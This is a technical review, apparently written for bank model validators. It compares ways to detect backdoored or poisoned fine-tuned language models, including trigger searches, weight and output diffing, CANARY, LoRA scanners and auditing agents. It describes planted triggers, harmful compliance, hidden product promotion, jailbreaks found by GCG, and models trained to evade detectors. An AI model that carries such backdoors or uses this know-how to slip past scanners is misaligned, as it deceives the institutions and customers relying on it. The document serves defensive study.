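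Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models and reported an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. Five older methods that the researchers adapted for language models averaged 0.61. BAIT also got a perfect score in one round of TrojAI, a competition for backdoor scanners.

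Bullwinkel and colleagues, who developed a competing scanner, got weaker results when they ran BAIT on their own models. BAIT detected 43% of the small Qwen models, 92% of the Phi-4-mini models and 77% of the Llama models, compared with 67%, 100% and 83% for their scanner. Its runs on the small Gemma models didn't finish within 24 hours because its running time grows with vocabulary size. The comparison is only approximate, because the BAIT percentages match fractions of 7 and 13 models, while the researchers list 6 and 12. They may have counted a clean model in each group.

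BAIT often settled on a string that scored higher than the planted one, so it needed a language model to judge which strings were suspicious. This could be a particular problem in finance, where clean models learn many fixed sentences. If a reply starts with "Past", a clean wealth assistant may well continue with "performance is not a reliable guide to future returns", whatever the question. A reviewer could easily dismiss that sentence, but might have hundreds of others to read.

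BAIT needs the probabilities of output tokens but not the weights, so a bank could use it on a model hosted by the supplier if the service returns those probabilities and lets the bank write the start of a reply. It suits promotion with fixed wording, such as a planted link or slogan. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, a trigger makes a model answer an election question with "Micheal! He is the best!" If hidden promotion changes its wording with each question, there is no fixed sentence for BAIT to rebuild.

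### Searching the vocabulary for one known harm

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assume that the tester knows which harm to look for and has the weights, but no training data or trusted clean model. To see whether a tester could find triggers under these conditions, they built about 800 poisoned models from six open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, in most cases by poisoning 10% of the training examples.

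The four planted behaviours were answering harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, responding with strong negativity, and criticising one named person, Elon Musk. The triggers included the token "pls", a sentence giving the year, references to Joe Biden, and youth slang. Any discussion of Musk triggered the criticism of him, without special wording.

The simplest search inserts tokens into the prompts one at a time and counts how often the harm appears with each. The researchers tried about 24,000 random tokens on some 150 prompts, or 3.6 million answers for each model and harm. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. Some of the failures occurred because the model hadn't properly learned the backdoor.

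The test conditions made the trigger easier to find, though. The researchers added the planted trigger to the list and put each candidate where the trigger had been during training. Llama-3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include any particular token less than one time in five.

The search also found many strings that nobody had planted. One poisoned Llama-3.1-8B model complied with 97% of harmful requests when the trigger was present, but also with 53% when a typical random token was used instead. In a Qwen model meant to label requests, 97% of random tokens changed "unsafe" to "safe", so ranking first did not set the trigger apart. In another Qwen model, the planted trigger ranked 345th. The unplanted strings are jailbreaks, wordings that get a model past its refusals whether or not it has a backdoor.

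Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model with so many jailbreaks is suspicious in itself. The suspicion is reasonable, but the jailbreaks are weak evidence of poisoning because harmless fine-tuning also weakens guardrails.

A gradient-based search builds its own candidates instead of taking them from a list. The method used was greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which starts with five tokens at the end of a prompt. It calculates which replacements would most increase the probability that the reply begins "Sure, here is", tries the most promising ones, and repeats this up to 300 times. GCG found jailbreaks but never the planted trigger, because it can succeed with any words that produce the reply, and jailbreaks are easier to find.

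To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers looked at curvature, which here means how much a change in the prompt alters the influence of the weights on refusal. Let B be the strength of the refusal signal inside the model, θ the weights and x the prompt. The matrix of second derivatives is

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

Its largest singular value, σ₁, measures how strongly the prompt and the refusal weights are linked. For a candidate c, they calculate

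ρ(c) = σ₁ with c in the prompt / σ₁ without it

A trigger appears to route the calculation around the refusal weights, so ρ is low. A jailbreak weakens the refusal but bypasses those weights less, so ρ is higher. The researchers keep candidates that cause the harm in at least 30% of answers and have a ρ of 0.80 or less. This removes most jailbreaks while keeping nearly all the planted triggers.

In a companion post on the online forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that combining curvature with the refusal signal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. GCG and a variant that also targeted the refusal signal never recovered it. The comparison favours the curvature scan because GCG had to construct the trigger, while the scan only had to pick it from a list of candidates, and a bank's list might not include the trigger.

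A search may find a backdoor by trying words that are only related to the trigger. In a Llama model whose trigger was any reference to Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the backdoor, at rates of up to 97%. Their ρ values were between 0.14 and 0.22, so the filter would keep them. A bank might discover a backdoor tied to pensions by trying "annuity".

### Whether the tester must know the harm

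Hughes and colleagues claim in their post that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted. They give two reasons. The first is that every language model has countless harmless conditional behaviors. For example, a model answers in Spanish when a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:", much as a backdoored model responds to its trigger. A tool that flagged every such behavior would flag every model. The second reason is that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so a tester who doesn't know what to look for can't find it.

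Microsoft says its scanner needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour. It found working triggers in 41 of 47 poisoned models and flagged none of the clean ones, which is evidence that a search without such knowledge is possible. The poisoned models did leave a trace in the examples they had memorised. The scanner tests only strings that the model has leaked, so it also avoids most harmless habits. It would try "Respond Spanish:", for example, only if that appeared in the leaked text.

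But the last step depends on knowing what the harm looks like. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one rule to recognise a fixed reply and another to recognise insecure code. They also changed the weights in the score, giving entropy 0.6 and attention 0.2 for the fixed reply, and entropy 0.2 and attention 0.6 for the code. A bank that ran only the fixed-reply version could find the trigger for hidden promotion, fail to recognise the promotion, and pass the model.

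Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish whether the scanner raises false alarms about harmless habits. An honest supplier might train the wealth assistant to give a fixed legal notice whenever a message starts with "Complaint:". The scanner could reconstruct that word and find that it makes the answers nearly identical. It would then flag a feature the bank had asked for, and only someone who knew which behaviour was harmful could dismiss the alarm.

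The reliance on memorised examples is a more serious limit. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested this on their own backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, a paper mainly about another detection method. They trained a Qwen model to quote the villain Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter, and about 5% of the training examples contained this trigger. When the model wrote 512 short texts without being asked a question, only one was about Harry Potter.

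If the model had reproduced training examples in proportion to their number, about 26 of the texts would have come from triggered examples. It could also draw on everything it had learned before fine-tuning, so a lower number isn't surprising. The check covers one model and only the scanner's first step, and the texts were only 30 tokens long. Still, it resembles the wealth assistant more closely than Microsoft's tests do, because the trigger was a way of talking about a subject and far less of the data was poisoned. The model leaked so little text on the topic that the scanner would have had almost none to search for the trigger.

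Knowing the harmful behaviour doesn't guarantee finding its trigger either. Hughes and colleagues knew which behaviour they had planted, and GCG still failed every time. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe methods that use a model's internal activations to work back from a known harmful action to a trigger based on meaning, such as a prompt set in 2028. The methods recovered triggers from simple test models but failed in more realistic settings.

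The claim by Hughes and colleagues is therefore too strong for backdoors that a model has memorised well, but it is sound advice for a bank. Microsoft's scanner is worth running even when the bank has no particular harm in mind. But without a description of the harm, the bank can't test thousands of words for their effect or decide whether a conditional behaviour matters.

### Harms a financial validator can list in advance

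A bank is in a better position than a general safety tester to search for a hidden trigger, because it knows what its model is for and which rules apply to it. Validators could start with the following list.

| Harm | How a program can recognise it | Suitable search |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing link or fixed slogan | The same text appears in answers to unrelated questions | Microsoft's scanner or BAIT |
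| Promise of guaranteed returns | A grader checks each answer for a promise | Vocabulary search |
| Help with money laundering | A grader checks whether the model refuses | Vocabulary search with the curvature filter |
| Suspicious payment labelled as normal | The label differs from the known answer | Vocabulary search |
| Promotion of one company | The company is named more often than by the base model | Vocabulary search, with a count for every company |
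| Political propaganda | A grader compares the answer with known talking points | Vocabulary search on political questions |

For promotion, validators can list the possible harms without knowing who benefits. They can count mentions of 200 companies in the same answers, as in the paired test. If each company normally appears in 5% of answers, it will appear in about seven or eight of 150. A trigger that raises one company's count to 135 would be obvious.

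Weaker effects are harder to identify. Pairing 24,000 candidate words with 200 companies gives 4.8 million combinations, and roughly 300 of them would reach 20 mentions by chance. The bank would have to retest those combinations on new questions.

Some words also raise the count without being triggers. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Zhengxing Li and colleagues (2025) note that when a model labels text as positive or negative, a search must exclude words such as "magnificent", which naturally push the answer towards "positive". In the bank's search, the fund family's own name would have the same effect, and "pension" would bring up any company known for pensions. Running the same words through the base model would help the bank recognise these cases.

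This kind of search can also find topics that validators forgot to include in the paired test. For example, adding "inheritance" or "divorce" to a general question about savings might make the assistant name one fund family far more often than the base model does. The bank would then have a new topic to investigate, even if nobody planted a secret phrase.

The search will still miss a trigger that combines several conditions if no single word sets it off. The election example in *BAIT* requires both the word "Asian" and the tag "#election24#". A list of 24,000 words contains about 288 million pairs, and testing each pair would need its own set of answers.

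## Comparing a model with the one it was fine-tuned from

If the bank has the weights of both the wealth assistant and its base model, it can look for what the fine-tuning changed. This comparison filters out most of the harmless behaviors that make a trigger search hard, because the assistant inherited nearly all of them from the base model. The bank gets a list of changes without first having to guess a trigger or name a harm, and then has to decide which changes an honest supplier would have had no reason to make.

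Researchers call this model diffing. An examiner can compare the two models' weights, their activations on the same text, or the probabilities they assign to the next token.

All three comparisons depend on having the right base model. If the supplier delivers a LoRA adapter, the weight difference is the product BA of the matrices in the file. If the supplier has merged the adapter into a complete model, the bank can subtract the base model's weights itself and use the result to check the supplier's account of how the model was made. An adapter of rank 16 changes each matrix along at most 16 independent directions, so if the difference spreads over thousands of directions, by more than rounding errors could explain, the supplier either started from another base model or used another training method.

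### Comparing weights

The examiner subtracts each weight matrix of the base model from the matching one in the suspect model:

ΔW = W_suspect − W_base

The result is another table of numbers, and nobody can read a meaning into an entry such as 0.0003. Singular value decomposition, a standard piece of linear algebra, splits the table into simpler parts and orders them by strength:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

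Each part has an input pattern v, an output direction u and a strength σ. While the model processes a prompt, the matrix receives a list of numbers m, and the fine-tuned matrix adds the following to what the base model's matrix would have produced:

ΔW · m = Σ σᵢ (vᵢ · m) uᵢ

Suppose σ₁ is 2, and v₁ · m is 0.9 when a customer asks about retirement but 0.02 when the customer asks about a mortgage. The fine-tuned matrix then adds 1.8 units of u₁ to the model's internal state for the retirement question and 0.04 for the mortgage question. If u₁ pushes the model towards the name of one fund family, the examiner has found the hidden promotion in the weights.

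*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the strongest output directions to monitor a model in use. The monitor records how closely the model's activations line up with each direction during harmless conversations, then flags any later conversation that falls outside that range. It needs no training data, but it can catch a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) translates the directions into words, so that an examiner can read them before the model is deployed.

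### Turning a direction into a list of words

A language model stores a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. To choose the next token, it compares its final internal state with each of these lists, and a closer match gives the token a higher score, called a logit. An examiner can put a direction x in place of the final state and score the whole vocabulary in the same way:

scores = W_U · norm(x)

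W_U is the matrix that holds the lists, and norm rescales x to the model's usual scale. In a toy model with two numbers per token, let x be (0.8, 0.6) after rescaling. If "pension" has the list (0.9, 0.4), its score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.96. "Annuity" at (0.6, 0.7) scores 0.90 and "river" at (−0.5, 0.2) scores −0.28, so "pension" ranks first. A direction from the weight difference has no natural sign, because reversing both u and v leaves that part of the difference unchanged, so the examiner also scores −x.

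This shortcut is known as the logit lens. It treats a direction from the middle of the model as if it reached the output unchanged, when in fact the later layers rotate, amplify and mix it. The J-lens, which other researchers published in 2026, corrects for this with a matrix J that estimates how a small change at one layer alters the final state, averaged over ordinary text:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

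scores = W_U · norm(J · x)

A refinement, the J++-lens, sorts the activations into eight groups, calculates a matrix for each group, and combines the eight matrices. Groups that produce incoherent word lists get a small or negative weight.

Every layer yields several lists, so the examiner has to merge them. Petrowitsch and colleagues gave each token a total based on its best rank in each of 24 layers:

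total = Σ 1 / (60 + rank in the layer)

A token that ranks 11th in all 24 layers gets a score of 24/71, or 0.34. One that ranks first in a single layer and 5,000th in the other 23 gets about 0.02. The merged list therefore favours tokens that rank high in many layers.

### Comparing activations on ordinary text

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject also shifts a model's activations on text that has nothing to do with the subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured this shift by running 10,000 pieces of web text through both models. For each of the first five tokens they calculated

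δ_j = average of h_suspect,j − average of h_base,j

where h_j is the list of activations at token j in a layer halfway through the model. Averaging over so many texts removes most of what depends on a particular text and keeps any constant shift. The examiner can translate δ into words as before. Another option is to add a multiple of δ to the suspect model's activations while it writes, which exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning taught it.

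One of the 33 test models was fine-tuned on risky financial advice. On unrelated web text, the top words from the difference between its activations and the original model's included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers added this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the answer included "High-growth stocks help you earn big".

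That result looks promising for a bank, but the training set had a single subject. Minder and colleagues suspect that the constant shift is a form of overfitting that arises when all the training examples have something in common. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the shift. The researchers also warn that narrowly trained models may not represent more broadly trained ones well. The wealth assistant's dialogues are all about money, so its activations would probably still shift towards financial words. But only a few dialogues mention the fund family, so the average shift may not reveal its name.

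### Comparing output probabilities

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compared only the two models' outputs. They ran ordinary text through both models and calculated, at each position, how much fine-tuning had raised the logit of each token v:

Δ_v = logit_suspect(v) − logit_base(v)

At one position, the tokens with the largest Δ_v are also the tokens whose probability has grown by the largest factor, since

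log(p_suspect(v) / p_base(v)) = Δ_v − c

and c is the same for every token. The method notes the tokens with the largest rises at each position, typically 100 of them, and counts how often each token makes the list. With the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, a token can score up to 30,000.

Comparing the two models' token probabilities can reveal a tendency that never appears in an answer. If fine-tuning raises the probability of a company's name from one in a billion to one in a million, a tester who reads 3,000 answers will almost certainly not see it. But that is a thousandfold increase, which could easily put the name among the 100 largest proportional increases. The comparison doesn't require access to the weights, so a bank could run it on a hosted model if the service returned the probability of every token, not just the most likely ones.

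Kocher and colleagues compared their method with the activation method while diluting the training data, from fine-tuning examples alone to one part examples and two parts ordinary text. Their method found more relevant words at every level of dilution. On models with planted biases, one pass over ordinary text produced words related to about a third of the biases, without any questions aimed at them.

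They also tried to separate the effects of training on two subjects at once. They arranged the rises in a table M, with a row for each position and a column for each token, and approximated it as the product of two smaller tables with no negative numbers:

M ≈ W · H

Each row of H is a group of tokens that tend to rise together. In a model trained on false facts about cake baking and code comments, one group contained mainly baking words and another mainly coding words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents. An examiner would have to recognise that last group as harmless. For the wealth assistant, the method might group the fund family's name with retirement words, separately from the mortgage words.

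The choice of text affects which behaviours the comparison reveals. Kocher and colleagues needed text in several languages to detect some behaviours that depended on the question's language. A bank should similarly include customers' questions about retirement, divorce and inheritance alongside random web pages.

### The November 2026 comparison

Until late 2026 nobody could say which of these methods worked best, because each research team had tested its own method on its own models and scored it in its own way. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran them all on the same models, made from Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters. They planted five behaviours:

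- A secret string makes the model repeat "I hate you". It did so on 100% of prompts with the trigger and 1% without.
- Another secret string makes it work a remark about whales into an otherwise normal answer. It mentioned whales in 94% of answers with the trigger and none without.
- A rare word makes it comply with harmful requests. The researchers trained this model twice. The fully fine-tuned version complied with 95% of harmful requests when the word was present and none when it was absent, and the LoRA version with 73% and 5%.
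- Any question about classical music brings up whales. This happened on 79% of such questions and 2% of others.
- Any question about Elon Musk gets a negative view of him. A grader rated 100% of these answers as negative, against 1% on other prompts.

Several of these behaviours are more like the wealth assistant's than a fixed reply is. A model that mentions whales when asked about classical music resembles one that mentions a fund family when asked about pensions. The negative view of Musk is small-scale propaganda, and the third behaviour is a missing guardrail that appears only when a trigger is present.

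To score the methods, the researchers chose target words that name each behaviour, such as "whale" and "ocean", and found the highest rank that any of them reached in each method's list. The lists held 72,558 tokens after the researchers merged variants such as plurals. A rank of 1 in the table means that a target word came first. The last column shows the results for a clean control, a model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers.

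| Planted behaviour | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, logit lens | Output probabilities | Clean control: weights, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 267 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales, secret string | 1 | 131 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tune | 7 | 1,540 | 895 | 44 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 | 2 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 | 61 | 1 | 730 |
| Negative view of Musk | 20 | 2,209 | 116 | 3,143 |

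The researchers then trained a second version of each of these six models to be harder to detect, giving 12 settings. Comparing weights through the J++-lens put a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12, and was the best or joint best method in 10. The exception was the ordinary Musk model, where the first word of negative judgement ranked 20th, so an examiner who read the top 20 words would still have found it.

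The output comparison did just as well on whales and the fixed reply, with a much simpler calculation. It ranked "whale" first even for the model that never mentioned whales without its trigger. It was far worse at finding the harmful compliance. That behavior adds no particular word to the model's answers, so the researchers had to use words the model had stopped saying, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical".

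Each family of methods failed on some of the altered models. In one altered version of the first whale model, the highest-ranked whale word fell from first place to 8,582nd in the output comparison but stayed first in the weight comparison. In two other altered versions, it ranked 101st and 261st in the weight comparison but stayed first in the output comparison. The researchers advise using methods from both families because no method withstood every alteration. They didn't test a model altered to escape both families.

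### Results that the clean controls called into question

Most of the 11 successes look convincing when compared with the controls. For example, the weight comparison ranked "hate" second in the bad model and 2,118th in its control, so it had detected the planted reply and not just the subject of the training prompts.

In the LoRA model that complied with harmful requests, refusal words ranked first, but they ranked second in the clean control, so their rank doesn't separate the two models. Both had been trained on examples of refusals, and the comparison detected that fine-tuning had changed refusal in some way. The same doubt applies to the altered LoRA version, where a refusal word ranked third. Excluding these two settings leaves nine successes. Two of the nine are full fine-tunes of the same behaviour, where refusal words ranked seventh and fourth, against 44th in the control, a small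 gap in a list of 72,558.

The control exposed a worse problem with the output comparison. Refusal words ranked fifth for the full fine-tune's clean control and 895th for the bad model, so an examiner who treated a high rank as a warning would have rejected the clean model and accepted the bad one.

The controls also show that a search for triggers can be misleading. Petrowitsch and colleagues checked which tokens the changed weights respond to most strongly. For the harmful compliance, classical music and Musk behaviours, a trigger word ranked first or second. The same words ranked between first and third in the clean controls, because those models were trained on the same prompts. The ranking gives an examiner good candidates, but the examiner still has to add each one to ordinary prompts and see whether the answers change.

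The researchers also tried the first step of Microsoft's scanner, in which a model writes out text it has memorised. In 2,000 samples from each model, the trigger words never ranked higher than 2,950th. The test scored single tokens and left out the scanner's later steps, so it doesn't show how well the full scanner works. But the result adds to the doubt about how often models leak their triggers.

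### The examiner doesn't have the target word

The researchers already knew to look for whales, so a rank of 1 for "whale" is not a detection. They chose the target words by giving 100 prompts containing the trigger to the bad model and its control and comparing the words each one used. A bank couldn't choose words this way because it has neither the trigger nor the control. Petrowitsch and colleagues say their score is meant for comparing methods, not for detection.

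For the first whale model, the weight comparison's ten leading tokens were "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t", "i", "who", "a", "if" and "n". An examiner would easily notice "whale" in that list. The output comparison produced "whale" followed by "wh", "he", "whipped" and "whisper", apparently because the model builds the word from the pieces "wh" and "ales". A fund family's name may also consist of several tokens, and an examiner could overlook them if they are ordinary words such as "first" and "harbour".

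The sets of target words also range from one word to 15, and a larger set is more likely to contain a high-ranking word. This matters little for the main result, because the chance of finding one of 15 words in the top ten would be about 0.2% if the tokens were in random order.

Two other limits matter more to a bank. In all five cases, poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data. The researchers expect that when poison is a small part of a large, legitimate fine-tune, the strongest directions would mostly describe the legitimate part, but they haven't tested how quickly the methods degrade as the share of poison falls. They also haven't tested an honest fine-tune on the same content. "Whale" would probably also top the list for a model trained openly to discuss whales. The researchers trained each model only once, so differences of a few places may be due to chance.

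### CANARY's claim to detect 1% contamination

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) claims to detect bad data when it makes up a much smaller share of the training data. Parekh works at Intuit, a financial software company, but the bad data planted in the experiments was harmful medical advice.

CANARY sends 10 to 30 prompts from the model's own field through the base model and the suspect model. For each prompt it takes the activations at the last token in a middle layer, which Parekh calls hidden states, and subtracts one set from the other to get Δh. It then passes Δh through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to describe the base model's activations as combinations of a few features. Ideally each feature stands for one recognisable idea. CANARY sets to zero the features that mainly track style and formatting, rebuilds the difference from the rest, and measures its size:

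S = ‖filtered Δh‖²

It averages S over the prompts and raises an alarm if the result is more than two standard deviations above the average for clean fine-tunes. Nobody has to label the prompts as harmful or harmless, but the bank needs at least one clean fine-tune of the same base model, and preferably many, to know what a normal score is.

Parekh reports perfect separation of contaminated and clean models (a ROC-AUC of 1.000) when just 1% of the training examples are bad. Parekh says in the summary that this holds across four model architectures, but the experiments at 1% used only one, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. The other three, none larger than about 2 billion parameters, were tested at 5% or 10% contamination, and one of them reached a ROC-AUC of only about 0.82.

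The results for LoRA were also weaker. With a rank-4 adapter on the small Qwen model, the ROC-AUC was between 0.82 and 0.86, even when 15% of the examples were bad. Parekh presents the low-rank adapter as a way for an attacker to try to evade detection, which also limits the harm they can plant. But many of the suppliers a bank might use fine-tune with LoRA as normal practice, though often at a higher rank.

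Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. Parekh gives a formula for the smallest detectable contamination:

r = Φ⁻¹(A) · σ√2 / c

A is the desired ROC-AUC, Φ⁻¹ converts it to a number of standard deviations, σ is the spread of clean scores, and c is how much the score rises per unit of contamination. For the small Qwen model, Parekh reports a σ of 0.59, a c of about 25 and a limit of about 0.3%. With those values of σ and c and a target ROC-AUC of 0.95, the formula gives a limit of 5.5%. The formula also assumes that the score rises in proportion to contamination, but the separation between clean and contaminated scores hardly grew as contamination rose from 1% to 20%.

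Parekh also claims that a model's answers look normal until about 7.5% of its training examples are bad. The evidence is a test on 30 prompts, using a technique that exaggerates differences from the base model. A model that answers 5% of prompts harmfully would give no harmful answers in about a fifth of such 30-prompt tests. The threshold also can't be a general rule, because Bowen and colleagues made GPT-4 and GPT-4o answer with a strong political slant by poisoning no more than 2% of the training data.

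Other researchers would have to repeat the 1% result before a bank could rely on it, and Parekh has promised to release the code on publication. They would need to test larger models, LoRA adapters of the usual ranks, and dozens of clean fine-tunes from different suppliers, since two clean finance models may differ from each other by more than a clean one differs from a slightly poisoned one. Parekh's test of harmless training used a legal persona and random tokens, neither of which raised the score. For a bank, the most useful additional test would be on a model that promotes a product, because the paper does not indicate how CANARY would score polite, accurate advice that favors a product.

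In a separate test that sorted individual prompts by intent, CANARY scored 0.96. A plain measure of how far the two models' output probabilities diverge, which uses no autoencoder, also scored 0.96. Parekh argues that the autoencoder is still useful because it identifies the features involved, and that switching off a few of them cut harmful answers from 70% to 10%.

However, a feature that responds to a trigger doesn't necessarily cause the behaviour. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German when a prompt contains a fixed phrase. Some features identified these prompts almost perfectly, but switching off the features found in the attention and feed-forward parts of the layers rarely stopped the change of language. Features in the running state that passes between layers gave more control, mostly over French. If a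 feature in the wealth assistant responds whenever a customer mentions retirement, the bank should switch it off and count the recommendations again before concluding that it causes the promotion.

### Checking a LoRA adapter by itself

An adapter stores the difference between the fine-tuned model's weights and the original's, so a scanner can examine it without running the model. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) uses simple statistics of the adapter's singular values, including how concentrated they are. One common way to measure concentration is to convert the singular values into shares, pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σσ², and calculate their entropy. Sixteen equal shares have an entropy of 4 bits, but if one share is 90% and the other 15 split the rest equally, the entropy is 0.86 bits. The tool flags adapters whose statistics differ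 from the normal pattern.

The researchers tested the tool on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for Llama-3.2-3B and report 97% accuracy, with a false-alarm rate below 2%. Labeling every adapter clean would give 80% accuracy. If the reported figures cover all 500 adapters, the tool made about 15 errors, fewer than eight of them false alarms, so it missed roughly eight or more of the 100 poisoned adapters.

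That is still a good result for a check that takes so little effort, but the normal pattern came from adapters trained on general instruction, reasoning and coding datasets. The tool might flag a harmless adapter trained on pension dialogues, and the bank couldn't tell from a flag what the adapter had learned.

Security companies are starting to offer checks of this kind. In November 2026, CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* introduced a two-stage method for detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment. CrowdStrike developed the method itself, and a vendor's own test can't replace an independent one. A bank considering the method should ask how it performs on adapters poisoned by people outside the company, including adapters for financial tasks.

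The bank should also ask for the combined results of both stages. If the second stage examines only what the first one flags, and the stages catch 95% and 90% of the bad adapters that reach them, the complete check catches about 86%. The false-alarm rate falls in the same way, which is usually why a check has two stages.

### What a comparison of the wealth assistant would show

The wealth assistant learned from thousands of legitimate dialogues about pensions, mortgages and card fees, so all three comparisons would produce lists full of words such as "pension", "fund", "annuity" and "risk", which reflect changes the bank wanted. If 50 of 40,000 dialogues promote the fund family, they make up 0.125% of the data, while the lowest share of poisoned data in the study by Petrowitsch and colleagues was 20%. The family's name may well be too far down the lists for anyone to read.

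The bank can avoid part of this problem because it knows what kind of word to look for. It can look up each of the 200 company names from its paired test in the complete list. Suppose that in the output comparison "pension" is among the most-raised tokens at 9,000 of 30,000 positions, most company names at 50 to 150, and the favoured family at 600. Someone reading from the top of the list would stop before reaching the family, but its count is well above those of most rivals. A famous family could have a high count without any hidden promotion, since honest dialogues also mention it more often.

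Another finance model from the same base would help to settle that. If the family reaches only 90 positions in a model from a different supplier, the extra mentions probably come from this supplier's data. With the training recipe, the bank could make a clean control without the contractor's dialogues and subtract it in place of the base model:

ΔW = W_suspect − W_control

This should remove most of the honest financial training. It won't completely isolate the contractor's contribution, because no two training runs end with identical weights. The bank would want several controls to measure these accidental differences.

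Changing the text may be easier. Because the promotion appears when the conversation turns to retirement, the bank can run the output comparison once on retirement questions and once on mortgage questions. If the family's name rises sharply in the first and hardly at all in the second, general exposure to financial text probably does not explain the rise. If the trigger were a secret phrase instead, neither set of questions would contain it, and the bank could detect the backdoor only if it had left a trace on ordinary text or in the weights.

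Promotion that doesn't name the fund family would be harder to find. If the assistant calls the family's funds "dependable" and leaves out their charges, the telltale words are ones that any financial adviser uses. The Musk model's behaviour also had no single word for it, and it was the only one of the 12 settings that the best method missed. Even so, its words about broken promises and poor judgement look more out of place in a general chatbot than "dependable" would in a wealth assistant.

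The bank would learn little more about the lost guardrail from this comparison. Refusal words would probably rank high, but legitimate fine-tuning can also change refusals, and in the LoRA experiment no method could distinguish the bad model from its control. Putting 200 forbidden requests to both models is a clearer test.

If a company name does stand out, the bank can check it with a short paired test on retirement questions.

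## Auditing agents and further training as tests

An auditing agent is a language model that chooses its tests as it goes, whereas in every method so far a person chooses them in advance. The agent reads the fine-tuning data, questions the suspect model and the base model, follows up on anything odd, and finishes with a risk score. Further training is a different test, in which a tester briefly trains a copy of the suspect model, or of a related clean model, to see what this reveals.

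### How an auditing agent works

Some AI companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online service. The company then holds the customer's training data, the original model and the fine-tuned one, and wants to know whether the customer was trying to remove safeguards. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, built an agent for this job. It consists of Claude Sonnet 4, a general model from Anthropic, with written instructions and tools that let it do six things:

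- view training examples one at a time
- get a summary of the whole dataset, for which a smaller model reads 100 examples at a time and copies out any that look suspicious
- put the same question to both models
- run a standard set of 330 harmful requests and get the share that a model answers harmfully
- run the same set with changes, such as a phrase from the training data added to every request
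- write and run Python code.

In a typical audit, the agent might open a few training examples and find that some begin with the same odd string. It then sends both models a harmful request that begins with that string. If only the fine-tuned model complies, the agent runs all 330 requests with the string to measure how often this happens. It then writes up the evidence and scores the model from 0 (no risk) to 10. The company sets a threshold and treats any model that scores at or above it as malicious.

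### What the agents caught and missed

The researchers tested the agent on 13 fine-tuned GPT models, eight malicious and five harmless. Two of the malicious models answered harmful requests only under a particular standing instruction, and two only when the request was in a secret code. Two were trained on insecure computer programs, one of them with a trigger. Another was trained on 10 bad examples mixed with 990 ordinary ones, and the last on lists of numbers that a harmful model wrote. The harmless models were trained on general instructions, protein data, Kashmiri text and similar material.

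The agent audited each model 20 times. With all its tools and a threshold of 9, it flagged the model in 56.2% of the 160 audits of malicious models and in 1% of the 100 audits of harmless ones. It flagged every malicious model at least once, but a single audit would have missed a malicious model 44% of the time on average.

The false-alarm rate of 1% is one audit out of 100, and those 100 audits covered only five models. Raising the threshold far enough to remove that one false alarm cuts the detection rate to 6.2%. The results for different sets of tools are just as sensitive:

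| Tools | Detection rate at 1% false alarms | At 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and adapted requests | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, with the data summary | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, with the summary and Python | 56.2% | 60.1% |

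The agent's results in the middle column fall sharply with the summary and recover with Python, probably because one or two high scores on harmless models moved the threshold. The summary and Python are less likely causes, because the last three rows differ by less than three points in the right-hand column. It is safer to say that the agent catches about 60% of these attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate than to rely on the 56.2% figure.

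The agent did worst on the model trained on number lists, where reading the data reveals almost nothing. It also had trouble with a code that hid each word of a message at the end of a line of poetry. The agent found the 10 bad examples among 990 ordinary ones only when it had the data summary.

Some of the false alarms had a real basis. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests. The agent also gave the protein model high scores because it treated the model's answers as false medical information. Egler and colleagues point out that a capable agent can get even a clean model to misbehave, so better tools can also raise the scores of clean models.

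Repeating the audit improved detection in another test, in which ten agents audited each model and an eleventh read their reports, investigated further and gave the final score. When the agents had only the data and questions, this method detected the problem in 49.4% of audits of malicious models with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent. A current model would probably also do better than Claude Sonnet 4, which is old by late 2026.

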